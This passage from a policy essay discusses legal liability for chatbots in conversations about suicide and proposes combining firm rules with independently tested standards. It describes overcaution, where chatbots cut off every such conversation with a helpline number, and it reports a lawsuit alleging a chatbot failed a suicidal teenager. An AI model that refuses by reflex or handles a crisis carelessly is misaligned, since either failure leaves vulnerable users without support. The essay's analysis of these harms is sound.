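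A vague duty could also encourage defensive refusals. Suppose that for every 100,000 supportive conversations, a chatbot prevents three deaths and contributes to one. The company can be sued over the one death, but nobody can identify the three people the chatbot saved. If the chatbot instead cuts off every such conversation with a helpline number, the company avoids the lawsuit, but the three deaths are no longer prevented. Litigation already pushes companies in this direction. The suit over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, for example, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Doing so might have been right in his case, but a company that ended every conversation about suicide would abandon many other people.

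With detailed rules, companies know in advance what they must do, and regulators can check compliance cheaply. Such rules also help small services that can't afford lawyers to interpret a general standard. But companies may do only what the rules measure. Every chatbot in the audit by Nepal and colleagues would probably pass a test of whether it displayed a hotline, including those that then dropped the subject or barely asked about safety.

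A general duty combined with a few firm rules seems better than either alone. The rules should cover conduct that is almost always wrong, such as encouraging suicide or obstructing a user who wants to leave, and should require incident reports. For everything else, the law could presume that a company took reasonable care if it passed an independent test, monitored the live service and published the results. The test would have to penalise needless refusals as well as dangerous replies, or companies would again have an incentive to end difficult conversations.

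A family should still be able to rebut that presumption with evidence from the person's own conversations. The company should also lose the presumption if it found a serious fault through monitoring and failed to fix it, or if it changed the model without testing again. This would prevent it from relying on an outdated certificate to defend its current chatbot.
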